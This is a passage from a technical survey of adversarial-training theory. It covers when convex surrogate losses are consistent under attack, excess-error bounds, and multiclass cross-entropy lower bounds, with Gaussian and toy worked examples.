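lim sup R^ε(fₙ) − R^ε_* ≤ ½ P*(η* = 1/2).

With two equal point masses, all the attacked data is tied, so the bound allows an excess error of 1/2. The bad sequence in the earlier counterexample has exactly that excess.

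None of these steps requires a density. The logistic loss is therefore consistent for the two-point example with masses 0.7 and 0.3, though not for masses 0.5 and 0.5. The bound also applies to a finite training set, which never has a density. If a positive and a negative training example lie within 2ε of each other and out of reach of all the others, the adversary can bring them to a tie. With n equally weighted examples, each such pair adds at most 1/n to the excess training error under attack.

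### Why uniqueness is necessary

For the other direction, Frank builds a bad sequence whenever uniqueness fails. The construction starts with η̂, which extends η* to every point within the adversary's reach. The sets where η̂ > 1/2 and where η̂ ≥ 1/2 are both adversarial Bayes classifiers. Of all such classifiers, the smaller set misclassifies the most positive examples under attack and the larger set the fewest. If uniqueness fails, these two sets are not equivalent, so some set A between them is not optimal.

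Because C*_φ(1/2) = φ(0), a score of zero is optimal wherever η̂ = 1/2. The learner can therefore take an exact minimizer of the surrogate risk, set its score to zero throughout that region, and still have a minimizer. Now change those zeros to +1/n inside A and −1/n outside it. The surrogate risk still tends to its minimum, but the positive region is A for every n, so the adversarial error stays at the error of A. (A last step cuts off any infinite scores.)

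This direction uses the density to guarantee that A exists. Without a density, equivalence up to degeneracy can fail to be transitive. In the two-point example with equal masses, the classifier that is positive on x ≥ 0 is equivalent both to the one that is positive on x > 0 and to the one that is positive everywhere. Those two are not equivalent to each other, because adding a single point between −2 and 0 to the set x > 0 raises the error from 1/2 to 1. The label at x = 0 determines whether the error rises, because both classes lie exactly ε away from it. With a density, the points exactly ε from a classifier's boundary have probability zero, so labels on the boundary don't matter.

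### Finding every optimal classifier on a line

In one dimension, one can often check uniqueness by listing all the candidates. Frank proves that, for data with a density, every adversarial Bayes classifier is equivalent to one whose positive and negative intervals are all longer than 2ε. Each endpoint can then move a little without interacting with the others, and ordinary calculus applies. If p₁ and p₀ are the densities of the two classes and are continuous, a positive interval (a, b) must satisfy

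p₁(a + ε) = p₀(a − ε) and p₀(b + ε) = p₁(b − ε).

Moving the endpoint a slightly to the right exposes more positive examples near a + ε to attack and protects negative examples near a − ε. At the optimum, the two effects cancel. A condition on the second derivatives excludes maxima. The last step is to form every set whose endpoints meet both conditions, including the empty set and the whole line, and compare their errors.

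Take two Gaussian classes of equal mass and equal variance, with means μ₀ < μ₁. Both equations have the midpoint between the means as their solution, but it fails the second-order condition as a right endpoint. That leaves three candidates: "positive above the midpoint", "always positive" and "always negative". The threshold is the only optimal classifier when ε < (μ₁ − μ₀)/2. Beyond that value, both constant classifiers are optimal and uniqueness fails. (At the value itself, all three are optimal.)

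In this example, convex losses become inconsistent only when the attack is strong enough that no classifier can beat a constant answer. While ε is below half the distance between the means, the adversary shifts each class by ε towards the other, and the two labels are equally likely only at the midpoint, which has probability zero. Once ε reaches half the distance, the adversary can shift both classes onto the same Gaussian, where the labels are equally likely at every point. For means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the lowest adversarial error is 16% without an attack, 31% at ε = 0.5, 46% at ε = 0.9 and 50% from ε = 1 onwards.

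Even that failure occurs only when the class masses are exactly equal. If the positive class has mass 0.6, then η* = 0.6 everywhere once ε ≥ 1, and for smaller ε there is still only one point with a tie, so uniqueness holds for every ε.

Gaussians with equal means and different variances behave differently. Suppose both classes have mass 1/2 and mean 0, and the positive class has the smaller standard deviation. The adversarial Bayes classifier is then a single interval (−b, b), and it is unique up to degeneracy for every ε. "Always positive" is never optimal, because far enough from the centre the wider negative class outweighs the positive one even after the attack. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, Frank's formula for b gives these values:

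| ε | b | Adversarial error | Ordinary error of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 45.5% | 38.9% |
| 1 | 3.57 | 49.4% | 46.3% |

A convex loss is consistent in all three rows, but the classifier it leads to gets steadily worse on unaltered data.

### Non-uniqueness at every attack radius

Uniqueness can also fail for arbitrarily weak attacks. In Frank's example, the inputs are uniform on [−1, 1], and the positive label has probability 1/4 for x ≤ 0 and 3/4 for x > 0. Without an adversary, the best classifier is unique because this probability is never close to 1/2. The data satisfy Massart's noise condition with ξ = 1/2.

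For any ε from 0 to 1/3, every threshold between −ε and ε is optimal. For larger ε, both constant classifiers are optimal. When ε = 0.1, moving the threshold from −0.1 to 0.1 raises the positive mass lost from 0.125 to 0.2 and lowers the negative mass lost from 0.2 to 0.125. The total stays at 0.325 throughout because the densities are flat and positive errors increase at the same rate as negative errors decrease. If the classifier instead alternates labels in fine stripes between −0.1 and 0.1, it loses a mass of 0.2 from each class, and its error is 0.4.

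So a sequence can minimize the adversarial logistic risk while its error stays at 0.4. The adversary creates the ties by moving a mass of 0.075 from each class into the interval between −0.1 and 0.1. This makes P*(η* = 1/2) = 0.15, and the bound of half that mass on the excess error is exact. The attack itself raises the lowest possible error from 0.25 to 0.325, and the inconsistency can double that increase.

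Such exact cancellation seems easy to disrupt. In another of Frank's examples, the positive density falls linearly from 2/3 to 0 across [−1, 1] while the negative density rises from 0 to 1/3. The best classifier switches from a threshold to "always positive" at ε ≈ 0.225, and uniqueness fails only at that value. Frank observes that failures are often this isolated when the classes have different masses, but there is still no general explanation. It is also an open problem whether uniqueness always holds for small enough ε when the densities are well behaved and the ordinary Bayes classifier is unique.

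### More than one dimension

The theorem holds in any dimension, but the method of listing candidates works only in one, and the calculus argument has no substitute beyond that. On a line, Frank can modify an optimal classifier so that both its positive and its negative intervals are long. In higher dimensions, there is an equivalent classifier whose positive region is a union of ε-balls and another whose negative region is, but a single classifier may not have both properties. Frank cites a distribution found by Bungert, García Trillos and Murray for which no adversarial Bayes classifier has a boundary that balls can touch from both sides at every point.

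Checking an attack can still work in special cases. One such case has two Gaussian classes of equal mass and the same spherical covariance, in any number of dimensions, and an adversary limited by Euclidean distance. If ε is less than half the distance between the means, the optimal attack again shifts the classes towards each other. Ties occur only on the hyperplane halfway between the means, which has probability zero. Convex losses that are consistent without an adversary are therefore adversarially consistent for this distribution. The same check can't be done for photographs, because nobody knows the class densities or an optimal attack.

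Two papers from 2026 make progress on the geometry but do not settle uniqueness. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, prove that every adversarial Bayes classifier stays close to the ordinary one, in any dimension and for any norm. They assume that the densities are continuous and that their difference grows at least in proportion to the distance from the ordinary decision boundary. Within a bounded region, the gap between the two classifiers is then at most a constant times ε if the ordinary boundary is smooth, and a constant times √ε if it may have corners.

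Several optimal classifiers may still exist, but they can disagree only in a thin strip. Combined with the bound on ties, this suggests that for small ε and smooth boundaries, a convex loss can lead to an excess adversarial error of at most order ε. This would be reassuring, but the attack often adds unavoidable error of the same order, as in the uniform example.

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove uniqueness in any dimension, but for a softer adversary that can move examples any distance and incurs a penalty such as (distance/ε)^p, with p > 1. If both classes have densities and connected supports, the robust classifier is unique unless the adversary pairs all the positive mass with negative mass. As p grows, the penalty approaches a hard limit of ε on the distance, but uniqueness may not carry over. Frank's uniform example meets these conditions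 on the data, yet uniqueness fails under the hard limit at every ε. Kim and Kwon avoid the hard limit because it makes the game unstable. In the two-point example with masses 0.7 and 0.3, if the positive examples move from 1 to 1.001, the adversary can no longer make the classes overlap, and the best error drops from 0.3 to 0.

### Near-ties and comparisons between networks

Even when uniqueness holds, a near-tie can make the consistency guarantee almost useless in practice. In the earlier example of equal-variance Gaussians with means of −1 and 1, if ε ≥ 1 and the positive class has a mass of 0.501, the attacked data have η* = 0.501 everywhere, so the logistic loss is consistent. But striped classifiers with scores close to zero come within about two millionths of the minimum logistic risk, even though they are wrong on every example under attack. Training would have to get closer to the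 minimum than that to rule them out. Frank later replaced the yes-or-no condition with a bound that accounts for how much attacked data lies near a tie.

Consistency also doesn't justify choosing between two networks by their surrogate risk. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove that a loss ranks all classifiers by their robust error only if it is a positive multiple of the zero-one loss plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy can rank a far less accurate classifier higher. Suppose one classifier gets every example right by a margin of 0.001, another gets 99% wrong by 0.001 and 1% right by a margin of 10, and the adversary's perturbations don't change either classifier's scores. The second has the lower logistic risk, 0.687 against 0.693. Le and colleagues also attacked trained networks on CIFAR-10 and found pairs that cross-entropy and classification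 error rank in opposite orders under those attacks.

Finally, Frank's theorem assumes that the learner can use any measurable function. In a restricted class, where Zhong ruled out useful distribution-free bounds for worst-case convex losses, uniqueness alone doesn't guarantee consistency. In the earlier all-positive example with unit-weight linear classifiers, "always positive" is the optimum over all functions, but minimizing the surrogate still selects the wrong vector.

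## 2025: How fast classification error falls with surrogate risk

Consistency guarantees that classification error approaches its minimum as excess surrogate risk goes to zero, but it does not bound the error that remains when training stops at some positive excess surrogate risk t. Frank gave such bounds in 2025. They cover all measurable functions, whereas H-consistency bounds apply within a restricted class.

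Without an adversary, the bound of Bartlett and colleagues, ψ(excess error) ≤ t, makes the error fall in proportion to t for the hinge loss. For the logistic loss

ψ(θ) = ½[(1 + θ) ln(1 + θ) + (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)],

which is close to θ²/2 for small θ, so guaranteeing a tenth of the excess error takes an excess risk a hundred times smaller. Frank cites a 2021 result by Frongillo and Waggoner that losses with this kind of smooth curvature can't do better than a square-root rate over all distributions.

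The slow rate comes from inputs with nearly even labels, which Massart's noise condition rules out. If |η(x) − 1/2| ≥ a almost everywhere (so a is half the earlier ξ), the ordinary bound becomes linear:

excess error ≤ t / (φ(0) − C*_φ(1/2 − a)).

### Three bounds under attack

Frank carries this over to the adversarial setting by imposing the noise condition on the attacked data instead of the original data. As before, η* is the probability of the positive label under an optimal attack. There are three cases:

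- If some classifier has zero adversarial error, the earlier bound t/φ(0) applies, with a factor of 1 for the hinge loss and 1.44 for the logistic.
- If some attack that is optimal for φ keeps η* at least a away from 1/2 almost everywhere, and C*_φ(1/2 − a) < φ(0), the excess error is at most

  (3 + √5)/2 × t / (φ(0) − C*_φ(1/2 − a)).

- If the adversarial Bayes classifier is merely unique up to degeneracy, the bound depends on how much attacked data lies near η* = 1/2.

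The constant (3 + √5)/2 is about 2.618. For losses that are adversarially consistent for every distribution, setting a = 0 gives a bound that needs no assumption about the data. The factor in this bound is 11.3 for the sigmoid shifted by 1 and 105 for the sigmoid shifted by 0.1, so the smaller shift gives a looser bound.

For convex losses, the factor grows without limit as a → 0. In the earlier near-tie example, where η* = 0.501 everywhere, the factor for the logistic loss is about 1.3 million.

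Frank's example for the second bound spreads the inputs uniformly over [−1 − δ, −δ] and [δ, 1 + δ]. The positive label has probability 1/4 on the left interval and 3/4 on the right. If ε ≤ δ, no example can cross the midpoint, and a learner can use one constant score on each side. The adversary then gains nothing by moving examples, so leaving the data unaltered is an optimal attack, with a = 1/4. For the hinge loss, φ(0) − C*_φ(1/4) = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the factor is 2.618/0.5, or about 5.2. For the logistic loss, the difference is 0.693 − 0.562 = 0.131, so the factor is about 20.

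These factors are probably too large, because the general formula is loose in the one case where a better bound was already known. For the ρ-margin loss with a = 0, the formula also gives about 5.2, but Frank and Niles-Weed had proved a factor of 1 two years earlier. Frank acknowledges that the constant may not be optimal.

### Where the constant comes from

The proof fixes an attack that is optimal for φ, and therefore also for the zero-one loss. Suppose it moves a positive example from x to x′. Write G for φ(0) − C*_φ(1/2 − a), and pick a threshold score β > 0. Frank distinguishes three regions:

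- The fixed attack causes an error on this example whenever any attack could. The ordinary bound, applied to the attacked data, is then enough.
- Some other point in the ball around x gives an error, while x′ gets a score of β or more. The worst loss in the ball is at least φ(0) and the loss at x′ is at most φ(β), so the fixed attack falls short of the strongest one by at least φ(0) − φ(β).
- Some other point gives an error, and the score at x′ is positive but below β. A score this weak has a conditional risk of at least φ(β) for either label, so it exceeds the minimum by at least φ(β) − C*_φ(1/2 − a).

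The counterexamples to consistency fall in the third region, where the noise condition supplies what they lack, a fixed cost for weak scores.

Frank then chooses β so that φ(0) − φ(β) = sG, which leaves φ(β) − C*_φ(1/2 − a) = (1 − s)G. In the second region, the shortfall bounds the missed error with a factor of 1/s. In the third, the excess conditional risk must bound both the missed error and any ordinary mistake at x′, with a combined factor of 1 + 1/(1 − s). Setting the two factors equal gives s² − 3s + 1 = 0, so s = (3 − √5)/2 and 1/s = (3 + √5)/2.

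### A smaller constant

Splitting the cases at β wastes something, because the two costs can be added. Suppose x′ has a score α > 0 and the adversary could cause an error on every positive example that lands there. Per unit of attacked mass at x′, the shortfall is at least η*(φ(0) − φ(α)), and the excess conditional risk is η*φ(α) + (1 − η*)φ(−α) − C*_φ(η*). In the sum, φ(α) cancels:

η*φ(0) + (1 − η*)φ(−α) − C*_φ(η*) ≥ φ(0) − C*_φ(η*).

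The error at x′ is then 1 instead of min(η*, 1 − η*), so the excess error is max(η*, 1 − η*), which is at most 1. If the adversary can fool only some of those positive examples, both excesses lie proportionally between this case and the ordinary one, where Frank's non-adversarial bound applies. The same argument applies to negative examples. Therefore, 1 can replace the constant 2.618 for every loss the theorem covers. For a consistent convex loss, 1/2 + a can replace it, and for the ρ-margin loss the same sum gives the known factor of 1.

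No smaller factor works in the two-interval example. If the learner's scores alternate between 1/n and −1/n in stripes narrower than ε, every example is misclassified under attack. The excess error is therefore 0.75, while the excess surrogate risk tends to φ(0) − C*_φ(1/4) as n grows.

| Loss | φ(0) − C*_φ(1/4) | Factor in Frank's bound | Smallest valid factor under attack | Smallest valid factor without an adversary |
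|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.5 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Logistic | 0.131 | 20.0 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Exponential | 0.134 | 19.5 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 10.5 | 3 | 2 |
| ρ-margin | 0.75 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |

The attack makes the guarantee 50% worse for the first four losses, even though the optimal attack leaves every input where it is. Without an adversary, a mistake at an input with η = 3/4 raises the error by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Under attack, a function that changes sign near that input gets both labels wrong, which raises the error by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

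### When attacked data comes close to a tie

Most smooth distributions have some attacked data arbitrarily close to η* = 1/2, so no positive a works. Frank's third bound handles them through the function

h(z) = P*(|η* − 1/2| ≤ z),

the share of attacked data within z of a tie. Let H be the smallest concave function that is at least h, and let θ = ψ⁻¹(t/6). Then

excess error ≤ 6[θ + √(−2e H(θ) ln(2H(θ)))],

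where e is 2.718… The formula holds while H(θ) is at most 1/(2e), or about 0.18. (Frank prints it without this limit, but for larger H the square root should be replaced by 1, and the bound is then useless anyway.) When there are no exact ties, H(θ) tends to zero with t, and so does the whole expression. This agrees with the condition that Frank had found for convex losses to be consistent.

The proof uses the same three regions, but the threshold β now varies with η*. The penalty for a weak score shrinks near a tie, so the proof has to average over attacked points with very different penalties. It does this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which introduces the square root. The factors of 6 come from summing over three regions for each of two classes, and Frank describes the factor inside ψ⁻¹ as an artefact of the proof.

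### Two Gaussian classes

Take again two Gaussian classes of equal mass with standard deviation σ and means μ₀ < μ₁. While ε is less than half the distance between the means, the optimal attack leaves a distance of

D = μ₁ − μ₀ − 2ε

between them. If m is the midpoint, the probability of a positive label under attack is

η*(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−D(x − m)/σ²)).

Its slope at m is D/(4σ²), so for small z, η* is within z of 1/2 on an interval around m of length about 8σ²z/D. The density of the attacked data at m is exp(−D²/(8σ²))/(σ√(2π)). Multiplying the two gives

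h(z) ≈ 3.2 (σz/D) exp(−D²/(8σ²)).

As D falls to zero, the exponential tends to 1 and the share of near-ties grows like 1/D. As the attack gets stronger, the interval of nearly even labels widens, and the shifted classes put more data in it.

Frank's printed bound is H(z) ≤ 16σ²z/D, capped at 1. Its dependence on D is right, but it can't hold in general, because σ²/D changes with the unit of length and a share of the data doesn't. With σ = D = 1, about 2.8% of the attacked data is within 0.01 of a tie, and the printed bound is 16%. Measured in a unit ten times larger, the same data has σ = D = 0.1, and the printed bound falls to 1.6%, below the true share. The corrected line bounds h for every z as long as D ≤ 2σ/√3 (about 1.15σ). Frank's condition for this, μ₁ − μ₀ ≤ √2σ, is slightly too loose when the attack is weak.

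Even with the corrected line, the third bound is extremely conservative. For means of −1 and 1, σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, it guarantees an excess error of at most 0.1 only when the excess logistic risk is below about 7 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to verify in any training run.

Adding the two terms, as before, gives the true worst case here. Mistakes add the least logistic risk near the midpoint, so the worst function has fine stripes of near-zero scores in a band around it and is optimal elsewhere. The excess risk t determines how wide the band can be. An excess error of 0.1 requires an excess logistic risk of about 0.00055. The table gives the largest excess error, in percentage points, when the logistic risk is within 0.0001 of its minimum. The last column gives the result when the attacked data is treated as ordinary data, with no further perturbation.

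| ε | D | Attacked data within 0.01 of a tie | Worst excess error under attack | Worst excess error without further perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.8% | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 16% | 17 | 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 95% | 50 | 0.8 |

In the last row the stripes can cover the whole line, and every example is wrong under attack.

Near a tie, an ordinary mistake adds almost no excess error, because the other label is nearly as good. A change of sign within the adversary's reach adds errors on about half the examples there, however close the tie is. For small t, this raises the excess error for the logistic loss from order t^(2/3) to order t^(1/3). Frank's formula gives t^(1/4) with a logarithmic factor. For the hinge loss, the worst case is of order √t, which Frank's bound matches apart from a logarithmic factor. These rates don't account for how many training examples a learner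 needs to reach a given t, which Frank leaves open.

### Low noise in the data can disappear under attack

Checking Massart's condition on the data without accounting for the attack is not enough. The condition applies to each input separately, but the adversary can move examples from different inputs to the same point. For example, it can move positive examples from a mostly positive region and negative examples from a mostly negative one to a point between them.

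The two-interval example shows how abruptly it can fail. For ε up to δ, the noise margin is 1/4 and the smallest valid logistic factor is 5.7. Once ε slightly exceeds δ, the adversary can move the positive majority on the right and the negative majority on the left into the interval from −(ε − δ) to ε − δ. Both arrive with density 3/8, so the two classes are exactly tied on a mass of 1.5(ε − δ), which is 3% of the data when δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.12. Every threshold in that interval is then optimal, so the optimal classifier is no longer unique. No factor works for a convex loss, even though η is still 1/4 or 3/4 at every unaltered input. Frank's earlier example, with inputs uniform on [−1, 1], is the case δ = 0, where the condition on the data does not help at any positive ε.

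When the two classes are more than 2ε apart, η* is always 0 or 1, so the attacked data has no noise. It is an open problem which weaker assumptions on the original data would keep the attacked data away from ties between the classes.

### Changing the threshold

All these bounds apply to classifiers that predict the positive label when the score is above zero. Li and Telgarsky allowed other thresholds in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023). They showed that if a function's adversarial risk under a convex loss is almost optimal, its adversarial error is also almost optimal for a suitably chosen threshold.

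This doesn't contradict the negative results, which fix the threshold at zero. In the two-point example with equal masses, the bad sequence has scores of 1/n and −1/n on the wrong sides. Any threshold above 1/n labels everything negative, which achieves the optimal error of 1/2. In the Gaussian example with ε = 0.9, raising the threshold just above the stripes reduces the excess error from 17 percentage points to about 0.35.

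The learner still has to find that threshold, for example by estimating the adversarial error at several candidates on held-out data. The estimates will be too low if the attack used to compute them is weak. With a single score per input, the learner only has to search over one number, so this seems an easy precaution for anyone who trains a two-class model with a convex loss.

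## 2021–2026: Cross-entropy with more than two classes

Most image classifiers choose among ten or more classes, and adversarial training usually minimizes their worst-case cross-entropy, where cross-entropy is −log of the softmax probability of the true class. The minimax theorem for surrogates and the exact test for consistency both assume two classes and a single score. Part of that theory fails with three classes, and the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier can reach under attack helps show which part.

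### The lowest cross-entropy under attack

Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021), in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, computed this minimum for two classes and a finite data set. Their conflict graph has a vertex for each example and an edge between two examples of different classes whenever the adversary can move both to the same point. For each example v, let q_v be the lowest probability that the classifier gives the true class anywhere within reach of v. If v and w share an edge, their two probabilities at the shared point add up to 1, so q_v + q_w ≤ 1. Conversely, any numbers between 0 and 1 that satisfy these constraints are achievable. The classifier gives each input the largest q among the positive examples within reach as its probability of the positive label. The lowest cross-entropy is therefore the minimum of

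−Σ p_v log q_v, subject to q_v + q_w ≤ 1 on every edge and 0 ≤ q_v ≤ 1,

where p_v is the mass of example v. In the two-point example with masses 0.7 and 0.3, the solution is q = 0.7 and 0.3, which gives the familiar value of 0.611.

The problem is convex, but general solvers are slow on real data. Bhagoji and colleagues' algorithm first assumes that all examples of a class have the same q. A maximum-flow computation either confirms this or splits the examples into two smaller groups, and the algorithm repeats both steps on each group. On CIFAR-10 it was up to 3,000 times faster than a general solver.

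They compared the bound with trained networks on pairs of classes, using 5,000 training images per class and attacks of limited Euclidean length. These are the training losses on two classes of Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing:

| | ε = 4.6 | ε = 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 0.349 | 0.451 |
| ResNet-18, trained on soft labels | 0.326 | 0.419 |
| Lowest possible | 0.305 | 0.401 |

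The soft labels are the optimal probabilities from the convex program, with a lower bound on the probability of the true class. They close more than half of the gap at ε = 5.0.

The true gaps may be larger, because the networks' losses were measured with AutoAttack, which can miss the worst perturbation. At ε = 5.0, a ResNet-50 had a loss of 0.387, below the reported minimum of 0.401. No classifier can go below the true minimum on the same data, so either the attack missed some perturbations or the two figures come from different samples.

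The gap in classification error was much larger than the gap in cross-entropy. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that the surrogate explains only part of the excess error, since the networks don't minimize the surrogate either. These results fit the binary theory, in which a classifier with a small excess convex loss can still make many errors near a tie, though they didn't measure how much of the data was near a tie.

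On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, the networks reached a training loss of about zero, the lowest possible. Their test loss was around 1, and their accuracy under attack was just above 50% on a two-class problem. The bound doesn't account for this failure because it applies only to the training images. On Gaussian data in 100 dimensions, where the true minimum is known, the bound computed from a sample was too low.

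### Any number of classes and any convex loss

With more classes, the adversary may be able to move three or more examples to the same point. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the edges with groups of examples from different classes. If the adversary can move a whole group to the same point, the group's q values must add up to at most 1. Dai and colleagues used these constraints to find the lowest classification error, and noted that the same constraints also determine the lowest cross-entropy.

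García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, extended this to continuous distributions, to any loss ℓ(v, i) that is convex in the vector v of predicted probabilities, and to adversaries who pay a price for moving an example. Write μ_i for the distribution of class i, with total mass equal to the class's share, and L_i(x) for the loss charged to a class-i example at x. The lowest robust risk is the smallest possible value of Σ ∫ L_i dμ_i, subject to

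Σ m_i L_i(x_i) ≥ ℓ_A(m) − c_A(x, m)

for every set A of classes, every choice of one example x_i from each class in A, and all proportions m_i that add up to 1. Here ℓ_A(m) is the lowest expected loss at an input where the labels occur in proportions m, and c_A(x, m) is the lowest average price of bringing the chosen examples to one point. If the adversary mixes these examples in proportions m, the learner can't avoid the loss ℓ_A(m) there, so the charges have to cover it. For the usual adversary the price is zero within ε and infinite beyond, so only groups that can meet matter.

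The proof uses Fenchel–Rockafellar duality, like the binary one. It also swaps a minimum over v with a maximum over m at each input, which requires a convex loss.

For cross-entropy, ℓ_A(m) is the entropy −Σ m_i log m_i. Substituting q_i = exp(−L_i) and taking the worst m reduces the constraint to Σ q_i(x_i) ≤ 1, which gives the program of Bhagoji and colleagues with groups in place of edges. The optimal classifier gives class i a probability proportional to the largest q among the class-i examples within ε of the input. This classifier isn't unique, even though cross-entropy is strictly convex, because its values are arbitrary at inputs the adversary can't reach. For continuous data with a hard limit on distance, the theorem also assumes that this classifier is measurable.

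The adversary's side has a second form, which García Trillos and García Trillos call a generalized barycentre problem. For cross-entropy, the lowest robust risk equals

1 − min [ λ(X) + Σ KL(μ̃_i | λ) + Σ C(μ_i, μ̃_i) ],

where μ̃_i is the attacked version of class i, C is the total price of moving μ_i there, λ is a common measure with total mass λ(X), and KL(μ̃_i | λ) = ∫ log(dμ̃_i/dλ) dμ̃_i. The adversary tries to make all the attacked classes resemble the same λ. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim had derived the zero-one version in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (2023), where λ must be at least as large as every μ̃_i.

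For a fixed attack, the best λ under cross-entropy is the sum of the attacked classes. If the adversary incurs no penalty for moving points within its reach, the formula reduces to the entropy of the label given the attacked input, so an adversary who maximizes cross-entropy makes the label as uncertain as possible.

### Three classes that can meet only in pairs

Suppose three equally likely classes have one example each, at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1. If ε ≥ 1/2, the adversary can move any two examples to a common point. To move all three to a common point, it needs ε ≥ 1/√3 ≈ 0.577, the distance from each corner to the centre.

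Between these radii the constraints are q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1, q₁ + q₃ ≤ 1 and q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1. Adding them shows that the average q is at most 1/2. Since −log is convex, the cross-entropy is lowest when all three equal 1/2, where it equals ln 2. The classifier splits its probability evenly between the two classes that can reach an input. The adversary's best reply sends half of each class to each of the two points where that class can meet another, so the labels at those points are evenly split.

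| | Only pairs can meet | All three can meet |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case probability of the true class | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Lowest cross-entropy | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 | ln 3 ≈ 1.099 |
| Error if the label is drawn from the probabilities | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Lowest error of a deterministic rule | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A deterministic rule has to pick one label at each meeting point. Whichever label it picks, the adversary can fool it on the other class, so at most one class of the three is safe. If the rule draws the label at random after the adversary has moved, each class is right half the time. The gain disappears once all three classes can meet. (Dai and colleagues print formulas for the lowest error in both cases, but the formulas give the share classified correctly.)

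Randomizing lowers the optimal error over all measurable functions here, which it never did with two classes. An adversary who moves first can force an error of only 1/2, so the zero-one game has no value if the learner must be deterministic.

The cross-entropy game has a value, and a single softmax classifier attains it. Because cross-entropy is convex, averaging the probabilities of several networks is at least as good as drawing one network at random, just as averaging scores was with two classes. Randomness therefore does not improve the training objective, but it matters when the system turns probabilities into a label.

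Suppose training ends slightly above the minimum, with the probabilities tilted by 0.01 towards class 1 where classes 1 and 2 meet, towards class 2 where 2 and 3 meet, and towards class 3 where 3 and 1 meet. The cross-entropy is −ln 0.49 ≈ 0.713, which is 0.020 above the minimum. Each class is now the less probable label at one of its meeting points, so under attack the rule that picks the most probable label is wrong on every example, while a label drawn from the same probabilities is wrong 51% of the time.

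When the classes have unequal masses, even an exact minimizer of the cross-entropy may not have the lowest possible adversarial error. If the masses are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the optimal q is still 1/2 for each class, because the adversary can arrange even splits at all three meeting points. Always answering class 1 would give an error of 0.6. The cross-entropy minimizer is tied at every meeting point, so if the software breaks ties in favour of the higher-numbered class, only class 3 is classified correctly under attack and the error is 0.75. With two classes, an exact minimizer of the logistic risk always has the lowest possible adversarial error.

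### When drawing the label helps

If a network's worst-case cross-entropy is L, the average of q is at least e^(−L) by Jensen's inequality, so the adversarial error for drawn labels is at most 1 − e^(−L). This bound holds with equality in both columns of the table. For the most probable label, the corresponding bound is L/ln 2, which is already 1 when L = ln 2.

Drawing the label at random can also increase the error. In the two-point example with masses 0.7 and 0.3, the optimal probabilities at the meeting point are 0.7 and 0.3. A drawn label is wrong with probability 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42, compared with 0.3 for the most probable label. Probabilities that match the attacked data minimize cross-entropy, but when one label is more common, drawing from other probabilities gives a lower error.

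In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025), Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues studied how much the best randomized rule can gain over the best deterministic one. Both maximize Σ p_v q_v under the same group constraints, but a deterministic rule must set each q_v to 0 or 1. For five equally likely examples in a ring, each of a different class and in conflict with its two neighbours, the lowest error is 1/2 with randomization and 3/5 without.

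They prove that a gain requires at least one of three structures in the conflict graph. The first is a set of examples in which every pair conflicts but which can't all be perturbed to the same point, as in the triangle. The second is a hole, which is a ring of four or more examples where only neighbors conflict, and the third is the complement of such a ring. None of these guarantees a gain. For example, two-class data can contain a ring of four but never produces a gain.

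The gain from randomizing can approach 1/2 as the number of classes grows. If K equally likely classes have one example each, at the corners of a regular simplex with sides 2ε, an adversary can move any two examples to the same point, but not three. A classifier that draws its label at random can achieve an error of 1/2. A deterministic classifier is right on at most one class, so with ten classes its error is at least 90%.

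For the ten-class MNIST and CIFAR-10 image training sets, Dai and colleagues computed a lower bound on the error of randomized rules and an upper bound on the error of the best deterministic rule. The two bounds nearly coincide at the small attack radii common in practice, so randomizing can reduce the error very little when any measurable classifier is allowed. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 3, they found 3 million groups of three images and 10 million groups of four that can be perturbed to a common point, but adding the constraints from these groups didn't change the lower bound.

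The trained networks were far from these limits. On three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships), a TRADES network had an error of about 0.6 at a radius where the optimal error is close to zero and random guessing gives 0.667. Whether such a network predicts the most probable label or samples one is a minor issue.

### Power losses, the quadratic loss and fair packing

García Trillos and García Trillos also work out a family of power losses,

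(1 − v^(1−α))/(1 − α), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1,

where v is the probability of the true class. At α = 0 this is the error of a drawn label, and as α tends to 1 it becomes cross-entropy. As functions of the softmax probability, these are the comp-sum losses with τ = 2 − α. The constraints on q stay the same and only the objective changes. In the barycentre form, the Tsallis relative entropy of order 1/α takes the place of KL.

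The power controls how sharply the classifier commits itself. If labels occur in proportions m at an attacked input, the optimal probabilities are proportional to m_i^(1/α). For proportions of 0.7 and 0.3:

| α | Probability of the more common label | Error of a drawn label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.458 |
| 1 (cross-entropy) | 0.70 | 0.420 |
| 1/2 | 0.84 | 0.362 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 |

A smaller α would therefore suit a system that draws its labels at random, provided training still works. But as α falls to zero, the loss approaches the mean absolute error, which trained badly on CIFAR-100.

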